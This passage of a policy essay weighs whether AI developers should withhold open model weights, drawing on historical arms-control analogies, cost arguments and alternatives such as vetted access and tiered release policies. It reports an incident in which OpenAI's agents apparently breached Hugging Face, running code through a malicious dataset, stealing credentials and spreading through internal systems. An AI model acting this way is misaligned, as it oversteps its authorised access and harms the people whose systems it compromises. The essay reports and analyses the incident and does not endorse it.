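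The American signal also failed to convince the Soviets, its most important audience. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had merely hidden their work better. The convention had no inspection system through which they could have learned otherwise.

The main difference between that case and open weights is that a developer cannot publish weights secretly, so others would discover a breach almost immediately. According to The New Indian Express, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. A ban on publishing weights above a threshold would be easy to monitor in this respect, although developers could still dispute whether a particular model had crossed it.

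The second case is a closer match in terms of visibility. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from the ground or air to hit a satellite. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites five months earlier, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. China, India and the United States had also destroyed satellites in this way.

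Canada joined the moratorium within weeks. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same commitment, with Russia and China voting against and India abstaining. By late 2023, 37 states had joined, including every member of the European Union, but not Russia, China or India, the only other countries that had carried out such a test.

No country carried out another destructive test in the first three years of the moratorium, but that is weak evidence that it worked. There had been four such tests between January 2007 and April 2022, or about one every 3.8 years. If tests occur at random at that rate, the chance of three years without one is about 45% even with no moratorium.

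| | Biological weapons | Anti-satellite tests | Publishing matched weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader gives up | A class of weapon | Destructive tests, while keeping the missiles | Publication, while keeping the model |
| Can others see a breach? | Often not | Yes, from the debris | Yes |
| Can the actor reverse it? | It can destroy its weapons | Not easily, as debris can stay in orbit for years | No |
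| What capable rivals did | The Soviet Union signed and cheated | Russia, China and India stayed out | Chinese developers kept publishing |

Both comparisons understate what people lose when developers withhold weights. Open weights have many legitimate users, whereas civilians lost nothing useful when the United States destroyed its germ weapons or stopped blowing up satellites. Companies also differ from states because a government can order them to stop. A Chinese laboratory that ignored an American rival's example would still have to obey Beijing, so an agreement between the two governments could restrain developers that would not hold back voluntarily.

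Another difference makes the anti-satellite case a weaker model for AI. Every destructive test adds debris, so a moratorium keeps orbits cleaner even if only some countries observe it. But a single release of dangerous weights can undo every other developer's restraint. Restraint can therefore protect a future threshold only if the developers most able to cross it also hold back. In both historical cases, those most able to do what the leader had given up did not follow its example.

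## What does restraint cost, and who pays?

Since rivals may not follow a developer that withholds its weights, withholding is worthwhile only if it costs little. Critics say it costs a lot and dismiss it as costly symbolism. In its strongest form, the objection lists five losses:

- researchers can't study or modify the model,
- users have less choice and less control over the software they rely on,
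- defenders have weaker tools,
- less careful developers gain market share,
- and a few companies gain power over a technology that many people need.

These losses are less severe when a comparable model is already public, as critics of withholding assume, because researchers, users and defenders can download it as easily as attackers can. Suppose 500 university groups need an open model, the existing one suits 450 of them, and a new one would suit 20 of the remaining 50. Withholding the new model then deprives 20 groups of a suitable model. A critic who counts all 470 groups is measuring the benefits of release against a world with no open models, but its risks against a world that already has one.

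Defenders of withholding can make a similar mistake. They hope other developers will follow the example, but if many do, the public will eventually lose whole generations of open models. The expected-value rule should therefore subtract the good a later release would do from the harm. If that release would do 200 units of harm and 150 of good, preventing it is worth only 50. If withholding loses 1 unit of good, it then has to raise the chance of prevention by two percentage points to break even, rather than the half point required when the later release's good is ignored.

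### Research, choice and control

*Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including Artzi's own at Cornell. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Both were talking about open models in general, and a group that already has GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 can continue most of its work if one more developer withholds its weights.

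The main exception is research on the withheld model itself. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that auditors with access to the weights can look for hidden faults, such as a tendency to put back doors in code. Another company's weights don't help much with this. The loss is greatest when millions of people use the withheld model through a hosted service, because they depend on a system that outsiders can test only by sending it questions.

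Businesses want open weights so that they can adapt a model, keep their data private and save money. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared over 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the European bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. Revolut made this saving with models that were already public. A further release would mostly help customers whom the existing models serve badly, such as those with weaker hardware or those who can't use Chinese software.

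Open weights also protect users from losing access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic had no way to cut off only those users, so it cut off everyone, and the models were offline for nearly three weeks. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order hurt people defending against cyberattacks. The risk of another shutdown is a good reason for a company to keep a capable open model ready, but a company that already has one gains little from a second.

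### The Hugging Face investigation

The critics' best example is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events that staff wanted to analyse with AI models.

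Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with leading hosted models. This required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive data within the company.

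CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder, as concluding that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". He has an interest in that conclusion because his company hosts open models. But the incident supports part of it, since without a capable open model, Hugging Face would have had to do more of the analysis by hand while the breach was still recent.

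The investigation would have gone the same way if another developer had been withholding an equivalent of GLM-5.2 that week, so the incident doesn't show that Hugging Face needed two such models. A second model helps when the first one fails. Suppose GLM-5.2 can handle 90% of investigations like this one, and a comparable model could handle half of the rest. Adding the second model would raise the share defenders can handle from 90% to 95%. That gain is worth having, but the same differences between the models can also help an attacker who gets stuck with the first. When two models are close substitutes, withholding one does little to hurt defenders or hinder attackers.

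A second model could be more valuable if it ran on cheaper hardware. A commenter on the disclosure asked whether a small company could analyse an attack with Qwen3.6 27B or would need an expensive server. A new model with GLM-5.2's skills that ran on an ordinary workstation would help that company considerably. It would also make those skills cheaper for criminals to use, so in practice it would not be a close match for GLM-5.2.

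Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. This is a strong criticism of clumsy filters on hosted models but a weaker one of withholding weights, because defenders can download the same public model as attackers. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.

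OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved security teams fewer restrictions. That would prevent some refusals, but a company has to join before it is attacked, and it still has to send its data to OpenAI.

The July 2026 open letter published by Microsoft (2026) says defenders need models comparable in capability to those of attackers. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing a defence would take years. The Hugging Face incident is not evidence against this, because it concerned hacking, where an investigator can use a model immediately.

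### Market share and power

When a comparable model is already public, researchers and defenders lose less if a developer withholds its weights, but the developer loses more market share. The closer the match, the more easily potential users can choose a competitor. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Hugging Face data showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year. Cybernews reports a Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year.

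This shift matters to the public if the competitor is less careful. GLM-5.2, for example, refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks. Determined attackers can remove refusals from any open model, but most users never modify the models they download, so a careful developer's default settings can still prevent accidents and casual misuse. When that developer withholds its weights, users who would have chosen its model lose that protection.

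Withholding weights hurts some developers much more than others. Thinking Machines sells customisation of open models, so withholding would undermine its main business. Anthropic has prospered while keeping its weights private. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, cites a Bloomberg report that its annual revenue rate reached $65 billion, up from $47 billion in May. But Anthropic has lost goodwill. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes strained relations with developers, policymakers and partners, although these also had other causes, such as a fight with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

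Losses to researchers or small businesses don't make withholding weights a more credible signal of a company's commitment to safety. When a company with a profitable hosted service withholds its weights, the public may lose a lot while the company proves very little about that commitment.

Concentrated power is a longer-term fear. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses must rent essential tools from a handful of companies. The open letter adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article from October.

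Publishing a model that only matches those already public would do little to reduce the power of the companies with the most capable models. According to the same article, the top eight models on one leaderboard were all closed. Another open model several months behind them would not change that. Kahn reports that Amodei also argues open weights only partly address the problem, because people still need computing power to train and run models.

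Another release could help spread power among the developers of open models. If nearly all the best open models come from a few Chinese companies, users depend on those companies to keep publishing. If the companies stopped, users could keep their existing copies but would get no new generation of models. Artzi points out that training, unlike ordinary open-source programming, requires expensive hardware and energy, and asks who will pay for it. He adds that if open models rely heavily on distillation from closed ones, the closed laboratories are already paying part of the cost. Another developer with the money and willingness to publish would therefore give users some protection if the others stopped. Losing that protection may be the largest remaining drawback of withholding weights when a comparable model is already public.

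### Who benefits from the safety argument?

Critics suspected throughout 2026 that closed developers used safety arguments to protect their sales. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports the charge that Anthropic talks down open models because they are cheaper competition. David Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear to achieve regulatory capture. OpenAI faced a similar charge. It signed the July letter but, according to The Decoder, was reportedly still lobbying against open weights.

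Amodei answered that a ban on Chinese models "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal". He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage, citing exemptions based on revenue or training costs. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese models "are not an argument against openness". The company wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly and getting powerful tools to defenders.

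Anthropic's record only partly supports its critics. The Decoder credits Amodei with consistency because he had also warned about his own models, and those warnings helped prompt the government restrictions that took them offline. A company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to give such warnings. Yet Axios reports that Anthropic disputed the seriousness of a flaw in its own product when the White House raised it, and that this dispute triggered the restrictions. Neither episode shows why Anthropic keeps its weights private, since it has both commercial and safety reasons to do so.

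Siegler, in *Thoughts on "Open" Models*, writes that critics will call security a fig leaf for Anthropic, but considers it "a pretty decent sized fig leaf" given how often AI creates new security risks. He also sees conflicts of interest among supporters of open models. Nvidia doesn't want one or two AI companies to gain bargaining power over it, and it keeps its own valuable software, CUDA, closed. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a manifesto in which Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available AI as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. At the time, Meta was developing mostly closed models.

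Artzi thinks opportunism on all sides has made the debate shallow, perhaps deliberately. OpenAI and Anthropic have high valuations to defend, he writes, while Nvidia gains from having many customers too small to develop their own chips, and academics support openness because they need it. He also criticises Hugging Face for proposing that OpenAI settle the breach with $100 million for its platform, which he suspects was meant to attract users. Artzi discloses that he works for Google DeepMind, though he writes as a Cornell professor and leaves Google out of the discussion.

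He still takes the safety concern seriously, comparing closed weights to a pistol locked in a cabinet and open ones to a pistol left on the table. The comparison fits less well when a comparable model is already public. A company's financial interest doesn't make its claims about risk false. Outsiders can test those claims directly on public models but can't test the company's motives, so the accusation weakens withholding as a signal much more than it weakens the evidence of danger.

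### When a warning looks exaggerated

Withholding a harmless model on safety grounds can lead people to ignore a better-founded warning later. The risk is greater when a comparable model is already public, because people can see whether that model causes harm. If a year passes without a serious attack, observers will reasonably conclude that the withheld model would have been harmless too.

Each false warning further weakens a company's credibility. Suppose officials act on a company's warnings only if at least one in four has proved correct. A company that has warned about three harmless models and one dangerous one just meets that standard. If it then withholds four more models that public ones already match, issues alarming statements about each, and all four prove harmless, its record falls to one in eight and officials stop acting on its warnings.

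In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of turning the public against AI with his warnings, and worried that this would hurt American companies. Amodei replied that the underlying problem was a crisis of trust, and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. If he is right, a company won't become credible through correct warnings alone.

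Some warnings hold up well. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it knew of that could build sophisticated exploits on its own, because it expected other developers to reach the same level. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it also had strong abilities of this kind. The researchers work for Anthropic, but the US government's testing centre had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities twelve days earlier. Anthropic's prediction was specific enough for others to check, unlike a general statement that open weights are dangerous.

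Successful precautions can also make a warning look exaggerated. While Anthropic restricted Mythos, the defenders it gave access to found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If they fixed enough of them, later attacks would do less damage, and people could wrongly conclude that the danger was never serious.

A developer can avoid some of this by separating its reason for withholding from its assessment of the model. It could say that publishing would add little risk and that it is withholding the weights to support a general limit. Nobody could call that a false alarm if no attack followed. But the developer would openly concede the critics' point about symbolism, as Connor Leahy did in 2019.

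### Cheaper ways to send the message

Each alternative to indefinite withholding gives up some of its claimed benefits.

| Alternative | Credibility of thresholds | Room for later regulation | Effect on the norm against open release | Who still pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights with full test results | Helps if outsiders can repeat the tests | Gives officials evidence but no control over copies | Makes tested releases look acceptable | Almost nobody |
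| Delayed or staged release | Helps if the developer keeps to its conditions | Lasts until the weights are public | Supports caution, but not a permanent limit | Users, during the delay |
| Access for vetted researchers and defenders | Keeps most of the benefit | Keeps most of the benefit | Keeps most of the benefit | People who don't get access |
| Publishing the weights with a stated stopping point | Helps at higher thresholds if the limit is specific | Covers only more capable models | Weakens the norm below the limit | Almost nobody, until the limit applies |

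Test results are useful whether or not the developer releases the weights. AI Frontiers suggests that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their release decisions. This would show how carefully a developer had assessed the risks, but not that it would ever refuse to publish the weights.

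Delaying release, as Thinking Machines proposes in its staged approach, only partly addresses that weakness. Siegler suggests a more formal system in which frontier models stay closed and developers publish open variants distilled from them after a set period. One advantage is that a rival's release can't shorten a fixed period. But when a comparable model is already public, waiting gives defenders no extra time to prepare for the capability the models share, and only helps testers find faults specific to the new one. Waiting can also hurt the developer, because a model held back for three months may be outdated when it appears.

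Of the available compromises, vetted access preserves the most, because it keeps the simple limit against publishing weights while giving researchers and security teams much of what they need. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos, worked this way, although its head start for defenders depended on attackers not yet having a similar model. When a comparable model is already public, vetted access mainly reduces what outsiders lose when the weights are withheld. The developer could even give the weights to vetted laboratories, which would let them modify the model and keep their data in-house. A leak would do less harm than usual because a comparable model is already available, though it would still undo the decision to withhold. Delangue's objection still applies, since vetted access reaches only selected defenders and the companies left out are likely to be small.

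A developer that releases its weights and states when it would stop gives up restraint now but makes a clearer promise about future releases. DeepSeek came close to this with a risk policy in December 2026. According to Inc. Russia, the policy has three levels, which DeepSeek applies separately to hacking, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode also reported the policy in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

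| Level | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open models, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, possibly with staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models in at least one area | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin; otherwise DeepSeek may delay, substitute another model or limit some capabilities |

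Under this policy, a model that only matches the best public one gets extra scrutiny instead of an automatic exemption. The announcement is more informative coming from DeepSeek than it would be from OpenAI or Anthropic, because open weights are one of DeepSeek's main advantages over them. The announcement doesn't show that DeepSeek was following American restraint, and DeepSeek has not yet withheld a model under the policy.

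The policy's weakness is that its levels shift as other models improve. Suppose the best closed model scores 90 on a hacking test, the best open one scores 80, and DeepSeek has a model that scores 92, which puts it at L3. If a closed developer reaches 100 six months later, DeepSeek's model drops to L2, though it is just as dangerous. A stopping point based on what a model can do, such as completing AISI's 32-step network attack unaided, would stay fixed, and outsiders could tell whether DeepSeek had kept its promise.
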